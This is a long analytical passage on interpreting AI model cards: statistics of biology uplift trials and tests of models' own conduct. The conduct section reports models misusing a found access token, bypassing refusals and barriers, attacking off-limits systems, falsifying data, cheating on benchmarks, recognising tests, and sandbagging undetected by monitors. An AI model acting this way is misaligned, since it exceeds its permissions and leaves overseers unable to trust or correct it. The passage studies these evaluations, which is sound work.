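Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples didn't. This is called blind grading. It matters most for written plans, because a grader who expects the model to help may score a vague plan too generously if they know its writer used the model.

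Researchers should also choose the main outcome before they see any results. Hong and colleagues registered theirs in advance, as the share of each group that completed three core tasks. A trial can measure dozens of outcomes, and 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level carry a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^20). A striking result therefore deserves less weight if the outcome was chosen after the results were seen.

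Finally, readers should check how the analysis treated people who dropped out. In this trial, 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept them in their original groups and counted them as not completing the tasks. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison, for example if people who found the models useless were more likely to quit.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

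There are two common ways to express uplift:

difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure because it has no units, so readers can compare a test scored in percentages with one scored in items per minute. But it can give a misleading impression when few people succeed without the model. Two of the tasks in the laboratory trial show how:

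| Task | With AI models | Internet only | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 points | 1.25 |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 points | 1.58 |

Measured by the ratio, the models helped more with RNA quantification, but the difference in successes was larger in cell culture, at about ten in a group of 77 compared with three.

A low base rate also makes the ratio unstable. Suppose 1 of 100 people succeeds without the model and 3 of 100 succeed with it, a ratio of 3. If one more person in the control group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.5. When nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. That may be true, but a control group of 76 with no successes is compatible with a true success rate of almost 4%, and a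 single lucky participant in the group using the model could trigger the warning.

High base rates cause the opposite problem by limiting the ratio. In Anthropic's virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, the control group averaged 27%, so with a maximum score of 100%, the ratio couldn't have exceeded 3.7 however good the model was. The actual ratio was 2.5, and the difference was 41 percentage points.

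The ratio can still be useful for rare disasters, since tripling a small risk of catastrophe is serious. But the expected number of extra successes depends on the difference and on how many people try. A rise from 1% to 3% means 20 more successes among 1,000 people and probably none among ten. A card should give the results for both groups so that readers can work out either measure.

### OpenAI's study of 100 people

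*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which OpenAI published separately from its model cards, describes a trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants. Fifty had PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and the other fifty had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly split each group in half, so each comparison was between 25 people with GPT-4 and the internet and 25 with only the internet.

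Participants worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. An expert from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert checked the grades. The main scores ran from 1 to 10.

Accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI noted that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have required no correction. Statistical significance therefore depended partly on how many comparisons OpenAI chose to make.

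The experts may have gained more because they used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. Answers were also more complete with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, but OpenAI suspected this might be because models write at length, while people don't record everything they find.

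OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this conclusion might overstate what the study had shown. He made the same criticism of a trial by the research organisation RAND, which tested only whether people could write a plan for a biological attack but concluded that language models don't increase the risk of such an attack by a non-state group. The criticism of OpenAI seems fair because, by OpenAI's own account, its study could detect only very large effects, so it couldn't firmly establish an upper limit on the uplift.

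Elsewhere in the article, OpenAI was more careful, noting that standard significance tests guard mainly against false alarms and that missing a real danger may be much worse. It also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for increased concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, though the differences were again not statistically significant. This count probably reflects the danger better than the average score does, because an attack needs one very good plan, and the average can rise just because many plans are slightly better.

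### The planning trial in the Claude 4 card

The model card for Claude 4 describes Anthropic's 2025 trial, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, according to the Future of Life Institute. People with access to Claude scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical failures, according to Anthropic's account as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. The advantage was greatest with Claude Opus 4.

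Groups of eight to ten people can reveal only large effects. If individual scores in two groups of nine had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points within each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the group averages would be about 20 points, so a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance, while a gap of 40 would be convincing.

Anthropic's threshold for this trial is hard to interpret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that the control group scored 25% and that Anthropic associated "significant additional risk" with a fivefold uplift. That would require a score of 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, no model could have reached the threshold, and a result below it would have provided no reassurance. The threshold could make sense if scores could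 exceed 100%, but the card didn't give the range.

Anthropic also kept the grading rubric private. A detailed rubric might help an attacker, but the maximum possible score wouldn't.

Anthropic acknowledged in the card that it wasn't sure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift. It said it had funded longer studies of factors such as laboratory skills.

### The laboratory trial's main result

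Hong and colleagues published their trial as a research paper, not in a model card. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower in the group with AI models.

Readers can estimate the margin of error from the group sizes with the formula used earlier for benchmarks:

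- For the group with models, the standard error is √(0.052 × 0.948/77), or 2.5 points.
- For the internet group, it is √(0.066 × 0.934/76), or 2.8 points.
- For the difference, it is √(2.5² + 2.8²), or about 3.8 points.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7.5 points, which gives an interval from roughly −9 to +6 points.

The published interval is −9.9 to +6.9 points. Hong and colleagues used a method that works better when few people succeed. It starts with a 95% range for each group's true success rate, which is 2.0% to 12.6% with the models and 2.8% to 14.5% without. The ranges extend further up than down because a rate can't fall below zero. To find the upper end of the interval for the difference, the method combines how much higher the first rate could be than the measured one (7.4 points) with how much lower the second could be (3.7 points):

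−1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) = +6.9

The lower end uses the other two distances:

−1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) = −9.9

The trial is compatible with the models either roughly doubling the success rate or making people less successful. Adding 6.9 points to the internet group's 6.6% would roughly double it. The ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If one more person had succeeded with the models and one fewer without them, the ratio would have been 1.23.

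The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level would take around 350 people in each group.

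### How the trial can also suggest a 1.4-fold gain

Hong and colleagues also estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is compatible with the main result, which counts people who completed all three core tasks and is based on nine successes in total. The estimate of 1.4 is for a single task and uses the results of all five.

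| Task | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

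None of these differences is statistically significant, but four of the five favour the models, and together those four are stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. The raw ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, but the statistical model estimated it at 1.32 because it also used results from the other tasks.

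The 1.4 isn't firm evidence of uplift either, since its 95% credible interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model's assumptions are right. On those assumptions, there was an 85.5% probability that access to the AI models helped. This interval and the one for the main result both end at 2.62 by coincidence. Hong and colleagues did this analysis after the fact because so few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

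People with access to the models also made more partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the model group reached the step, and the group completed cell culture about six days sooner on average. It's likely that the models helped people get started and avoid early mistakes, but that either eight weeks was too short or the advice wasn't good enough for more of them to finish. In molecular cloning, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials.

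The result applies to ordinary novices using mid-2025 models. Forty percent of the group with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and people who used the models more didn't do measurably better in cell culture. Better-trained users or newer models might achieve more, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

### Epoch AI's critique of text-based tests

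Before this trial, Ho and Berg asked whether developers' biology evaluations measured the risk of an amateur making a weapon. They concluded that a model that does badly even on written questions probably adds little risk, but that a good result is ambiguous because a written test leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do.

Sceptics about AI and biological weapons point to two physical obstacles. One is hands-on skill, which people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. Neither multiple-choice tests nor trials in which people write plans can measure it. The other is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. The Claude 4 trial may have covered planning how to get such access, which is much easier than actually getting it.

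Ho and Berg found these objections inconclusive, because expert virologists don't seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the evaluations neither showed nor ruled out that models could enable amateurs to build weapons. They therefore largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

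The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. In the text-based trial that Zhang reports, novices were about four times as accurate with the help of models that included o3 and Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues gave novices many of the same models, but the estimated gain on a typical laboratory task was much smaller. The tasks and scoring differed, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much written tests exaggerate. But it is a good reason not to assume that a fourfold gain on written questions means a fourfold gain in the laboratory.

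However, practical skill was sometimes less of an obstacle than sceptics might expect. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it. Fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at molecular cloning, which involved choosing the right DNA fragments as well as working with them. Better advice might help more with such a task.

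The trial couldn't test the second obstacle, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials. Ho and Berg had pointed out that providing these can make a trial overestimate the real uplift. A short trial can also underestimate uplift, because a determined attacker may have more time and motivation than a paid volunteer.

### Expert exercises without a control group

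Anthropic gave experts one of two scenarios in its 16-hour exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the model card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, 13 of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they couldn't have completed the task in that time without the model. Fourteen of the 16 in a scenario about rare earths said the same.

These statements are evidence that experts found the model very useful, but only weak evidence of how much it improved the result, because nobody attempted the task without it. Participants who have just seen the finished report may find it hard to imagine producing it another way, or may underestimate what a simpler approach would have achieved. The answers also depend on the task. If the organisers chose one that normally takes weeks, nearly everyone would say it was impossible in 16 hours, whatever the model contributed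 to the quality.

The laboratory trial gives a specific reason to be cautious about such opinions. Over the study, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI models would have helped them, while people who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups were judging the models' help by trying to imagine the situation they weren't in.

Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is two normal working days, so the 15-day estimate, if right, implies a speed-up of about seven and a half times. The increase from 8.4 days could reflect more ambitious submissions, different graders or a better model.

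Other findings from the exercise are informative even without a control group. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant. If expert teams using the model couldn't produce a feasible plan, it didn't enable them to reach a dangerous result, however much time it saved. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. However, the teams had only 16 hours and reported significant problems with the software, so they might have done better under other conditions.

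Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wanted to know what score would have changed it. Adding a control group would not have settled that, because someone still has to decide in advance how much uplift is too much.

A control group would have shown how much the model contributed. If withholding all AI from experts seems unrealistic, a developer could give some teams the previous model instead. The Mythos Preview trial allows this comparison. According to *Section 2*, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. This shows how much the new model adds over the previous one, but not how much AI helps in total.

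### Cost, delay and ethics

Good trials need many people and a lot of their time. Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average and spent about 22,600 hours in total, and the researchers paid them by the hour. A trial with 350 people in each group would need over 100,000 hours. Even OpenAI's much shorter study required special software, a secure site and staff to supervise the experts.

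Trials with dangerous subject matter also raise an ethical problem, because each new group of participants learns something about making a biological threat. OpenAI ran criminal background checks, had everyone sign a confidentiality agreement, and based each task on a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers. It also limited the number of participants, partly to reduce exposure to the material. The small sample was a responsible choice, but it is one reason the study could detect only very large effects.

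Finally, the models may be out of date before the results appear. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, the month in which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Participants also got access to GPT-5 in the trial's seventh week and to Claude Opus 4.1 in its last, so the result is an average over a changing set of models. Waiting for a trial like this before each release would slow a developer's releases considerably.

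### A proposed framework for uplift studies

Vaccaro and colleagues propose standards for measuring what they call harmful capability uplift, including at least three test conditions: people without the model, people with the model, and the model alone. The third would show whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers. If the model does as well alone as it does with a novice, a future attacker may need very little skill.

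Researchers can't ask people to build real weapons, so they use safer substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks before drawing conclusions about the dangerous one. Their example of a minimum standard is that performance on the substitute should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results. That would be better than assuming the tasks are related, but a substitute that barely met the standard could leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

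They also want researchers to choose the smallest uplift that would be worrying and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the result isn't significant, they want researchers to test whether they can rule out an effect of that size, instead of only reporting that they found no difference. The conclusion depends on the size chosen. In the laboratory trial, the interval for the main result has an upper limit of 2.62, expressed as a ratio, which is evidence against a fivefold uplift, the example that Vaccaro and colleagues give, but can't rule out a twofold one. OpenAI acknowledged in its article that nobody yet knew how much uplift would be dangerous.

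To keep up with new releases, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to predict uplift:

predicted uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would estimate the weights (β₁, β₂ and so on) from past trials. They could then predict the uplift from a new model within days and save new trials for spot checks and alarming predictions. But there have been few trials, and each provides only a few data points. The prediction would also stop rising once the benchmarks were saturated, even if newer models helped people more.

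Ho and Berg suggest running in-depth laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every model. Developers could share the cost. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues. Participants in that trial could switch freely between three companies' models, which made it a realistic test of what AI offered novices in the summer of 2025. But because of this switching, the trial can't show how much any one model contributed.

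## Reading tests of the model's own conduct

Most conduct tests give the model an ordinary task and check whether it does something nobody asked for, such as using a password it found or claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. These tests became a regular part of model cards in 2025, as customers began leaving models to work alone with tools. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists investigations of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the ability to sabotage work, and whether the model recognises when it is being tested.

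Developers cannot list in advance every situation in which a model might misbehave, so they combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic uses reports from people who tried the model, automated monitoring of its work inside the company, a review of training data, and a large automated audit. The audit can create rare situations that reports from real use may miss, but these situations are less realistic.

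Studying a model's internal workings can provide evidence that its behaviour doesn't. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. This makes it less likely that the actions were due to an innocent misunderstanding.

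### From a scenario to a score

Anthropic calls its automated behavioural audit the most comprehensive alignment test it runs. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a page of online notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes how it worked for that model:

1. People wrote about 1,150 descriptions of situations.
2. A language model acting as investigator turned them into 2,300 simulated sessions, about two for each description. It could write the tested model's instructions, play the user and invent the results of tool calls. It could also rewind a conversation and try a different approach.
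3. A separate judge model scored the tested model's behaviour on about 30 dimensions, covering safety, honesty, character and possible obstacles to the evaluation.

Each step limits what the score can show. The audit is unlikely to reveal misconduct that the model has no chance to commit in any of the situations. Because the investigator can keep probing for misconduct, the results don't estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter it. The judge can also make mistakes, and if it comes from the same family as the tested model, it may share that model's blind spots.

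A model can score very well overall and still have a serious weakness. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model it had tested, but the model also had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests in Anthropic's agent tests. Readers therefore have reason to check the individual dimensions before relying on the summary.

### Replaying real work

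OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. Another model simulated tool responses. A monitoring model then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4, where 3 means that a reasonable user wouldn't expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it.

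In one case at level 3, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. The gap of 39 is nearly four times its standard error of about 10 (√(34 + 73)), so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the monitor judged misconduct from the models' written reasoning (chain of thought), and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misconduct that the monitor missed.

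OpenAI also ran tests that placed the models in situations designed to tempt them. These results depend more on what the models did:

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a second model's refusal to allow an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looking for a way around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits system during an extremely hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
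| Causing unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same office work, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Training a model on situations similar to a test can improve its score without improving its conduct elsewhere, so it matters whether the developer wrote the test before or after training. OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra's training ended. It wrote the hacking test in response to a real incident and says it built no matching training exercises. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training, so the results are some evidence that this training carried over to new situations.

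The zeros apply only to the situations tested, as OpenAI warns. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A reader of OpenAI's hacking test alone would have thought Astra respected such limits even when nobody spelled them out.

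### How recognising a test can change behaviour

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It matters because developers want to predict what a model will do when nobody is testing it. Training rewards behaviour that graders approve of, so a model may learn to be especially careful in situations that look like tests. This would make the test results too optimistic, even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone.

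Awareness can also make behaviour worse, because a model may attack a system if it thinks its surroundings are fake and no real harm will follow. In AISI's challenges, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how much this influenced its attacks. If Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would act in real situations. But AISI noted that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting out of bounds.

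Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an Anthropic experiment that measured how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. Researchers suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with that recognition, then repeated the behavioural audit. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while results on other evaluations changed little. The original audit may therefore have slightly understated the risk of misuse. The result isn't conclusive, because the suppression might also have weakened the model's general caution.

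### Stated awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to have another model search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. The rate of such remarks for Astra depended heavily on the test, so a single "awareness rate" means little without a description of the test. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of awareness in 9.6% of Astra's responses and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra in six scenarios designed to reveal deception or sabotage. It found stated awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's, and in 50.6% of Astra's at the highest setting.

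In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because evaluation awareness was high and Apollo had only three days for testing.

OpenAI tried to remove the effect of test awareness by excluding replayed tasks in which either model mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, similar to the 53% drop across all tasks. This makes it less likely that stated awareness explains the improvement, but the filter can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

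OpenAI also checked how realistic the replays were by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real ending from a pair. Sol picked Astra's new ending as the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected by chance. The check is useful, but it measures only what Sol could recognise from outside, and Astra may have detected other clues while doing the task.

OpenAI looks separately for what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. The distinction is useful because a passing remark about a grader may have no effect on behaviour. Metagaming became slightly more common during Astra's training, as it had during Sol's, though the change varied between datasets. OpenAI suggests treating tests with a lot of metagaming like benchmarks whose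 questions the model saw in training, so even a perfect result deserves less weight.

The GPT-6.2 card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi. Both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but the reported increase in awareness makes equally good scores weaker evidence of good conduct for GPT-6.2 Astra. Thezvi expects future Astra models always to recognise evaluations unless OpenAI changes course.

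### Unstated awareness

A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a low rate of stated awareness doesn't show that the model was unaware. The stated rate can also change for reasons unrelated to awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. Anthropic's study of internal activity found that, in about 29% of transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

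Anthropic measured whether Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested seemed to affect what it did. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant the evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

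These figures aren't comparable with the series that began with Mythos Preview's 29%, because considering the possibility of a test is different from acting on it. They also make Opus 5.5's record audit scores harder to interpret, since awareness of a possible test seemed to shape a choice in more than a third of its transcripts.

The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the Mythos 5.2 card reports little or nothing about whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers need both the direction and the size of the effect to correct the audit scores. The audit could still be a good guide to conduct if awareness changed only the wording of a refusal in most of the 43%, but it would be seriously misleading if awareness turned harmful actions into refusals. Repeating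 the suppression experiment from Opus 4.6 on each new model would help distinguish these cases.

### How cheating can spoil an ability score

Conduct also affects tests that weren't designed to measure it. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its standard harness. In one software task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

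METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures what the model achieved within the rules. This can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer as doing the work, which exaggerates the model's ability to do long tasks that have no answer to find.

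Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the horizon, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

METR still concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Quoting 11.3 hours as the measured basis for that conclusion gives the number more weight than METR did. A card that reports an ability score should say how often the model cheated and how the tester scored those attempts. It should also include the model's instructions, since METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

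METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later, OpenAI reported large drops in misconduct for Astra. The tests written after training make a real improvement plausible, but Astra was also more aware of tests and its reasoning was less informative, which would make misconduct harder to find.

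### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also make an ability score misleading by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it deliberately failed tests of dangerous abilities, its developer might wrongly conclude that weaker safeguards were enough. Sandbagging casts doubt only on low scores, because a model can't pass a sound test without the ability being tested.

Reviewers can check for sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning and answers for signs that it deliberately underperformed. If they read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no such signs, they could be fairly confident that visible sandbagging occurred in less than about 0.3% of all transcripts. They would learn much less about sandbagging that left no trace. As OpenAI points out, an intentional failure can look the same as an honest one when a monitor has access only to the model's actions.

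Testers can also compare a result with those of earlier models and related tests. An unexpected drop is a reason to investigate, and thezvi mentioned possible sandbagging when GPT-6.2's scores on some biology tests fell slightly. But a small drop can easily be due to chance, and a model that always held back a little might still show a normal trend. Fine-tuning the model on the task may bring out ability it was withholding, but if its score doesn't improve, that doesn't prove the ability is missing.

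Developers also need to test the monitors themselves, which they can do by instructing a model to underperform and seeing whether the monitors detect it. When OpenAI did this with Astra, the model was able to underperform without being caught, even by monitors built to detect sandbagging. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's conclusion about covert sandbagging: "we would likely be unable to catch it". The experiment doesn't show that Astra has underperformed on its own initiative, but it does mean that when those monitors find no sandbagging, this is weak evidence that Astra tried its best.

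### Whether testers can still read the model's reasoning

Many of these checks depend on a chain of thought that people or monitors can understand and that reflects how the model reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed about this by mid-October 2026. It checked for the four kinds of result in the table and, as a fifth item, outside access to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design. Each of the five was reported by at least one developer, but no developer reported them all.

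| Kind of result | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How readable the reasoning is | Reported, with its own measures | Reported, with its own measures | Reported, in line with the proposed scale |
| Whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning | Some tests | Some tests, of a different design | Not systematically in its safety reports |
| How well monitors catch misconduct | Reported on several test sets | Reported under several conditions | Reported on several set-ups |
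| How much the reasoning helps a monitor | Results with and without the reasoning | Reasoning alone, actions alone, and both | Reasoning alone, actions alone, and both |

All three developers reported growing difficulty in monitoring their models. OpenAI described a "substantial decrease" in how well the chain of thought reveals Astra's behaviour, and Anthropic raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative.

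Readers can't tell from these statements which company's model is easiest to monitor, because the developers define readability differently and use different tasks, test conditions and measures. Even results with similar names have different baselines. For example, all three developers reported how well a model can control what appears in its chain of thought, an ability that makes the text less trustworthy. OpenAI found a large increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Anthropic found a slight increase from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, using the prompt that worked best. Google found no increase from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Argon after allowing for the length of the reasoning.

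Allowing for length can matter a great deal, because longer reasoning is harder for a model to control. When OpenAI compared only chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about their form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. If another developer averaged over all lengths, its figure would depend partly on how much its model tends to write.

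A better monitoring score doesn't necessarily mean better conduct. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor that saw only actions caught Astra more often than Sol. OpenAI explained that Astra was no less inclined to hide the violation, but was worse at hiding it.

Outside testers can't settle such questions without access to the reasoning. Apollo compared Astra's evaluation awareness with GPT-5.5's because it lacked access to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. Davies and Bearman accept that developers have reasons not to publish raw reasoning, which can contain dangerous information and help competitors train their own models. They recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access instead, and that an independent verification body or evaluators embedded in the companies repeat the comparison.

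## Following a result to the risk conclusion

A decision to release a model depends on a chain of inferences, and test results directly support only the first, so a reader can accept every score in a model card and still reject its conclusion. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) accepts that a public document has to compress the evidence, but argues that readers should be able to follow the reasoning from a task to a judgement about the remaining risk.

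### The steps from a test to a release

| Step | What the developer concludes | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Result to ability | The model can or can't do something outside the test | Testers brought out the model's best performance, and the test resembles the real task |
| Ability to threshold | The model has or hasn't reached a level in the safety framework | The tested ability is the one the threshold describes |
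| Threshold to safeguards | The model needs certain protections | Those protections block the ways the ability could cause harm |
| Safeguards to remaining risk | The danger left over is, for example, low | The protections hold against determined people, and the developer has thought of the main routes to harm |
| Remaining risk to release | The company should release the model | The benefits justify the risk, including to people who had no say |

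OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra and hacking went through all of these steps. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the results that settled the first step. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

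The second step took more judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. One browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" systems, and whether the model met the first condition also depends on how much the experts guided it. OpenAI took the cautious reading and decided that Astra had crossed the threshold.

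According to Samadi, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development for one at the Critical level. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it secured its research environments. It also lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved checkpoints among its precautions. It then released the model widely. Crossing the highest threshold therefore changed the conditions of the release but didn't prevent it. Test scores could not determine whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

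The first step is weakest when a model does badly. Samadi notes that OpenAI's framework treats the ability found in any one round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may later bring out more. A verdict of "not reached" can therefore become wrong without any change to the model.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

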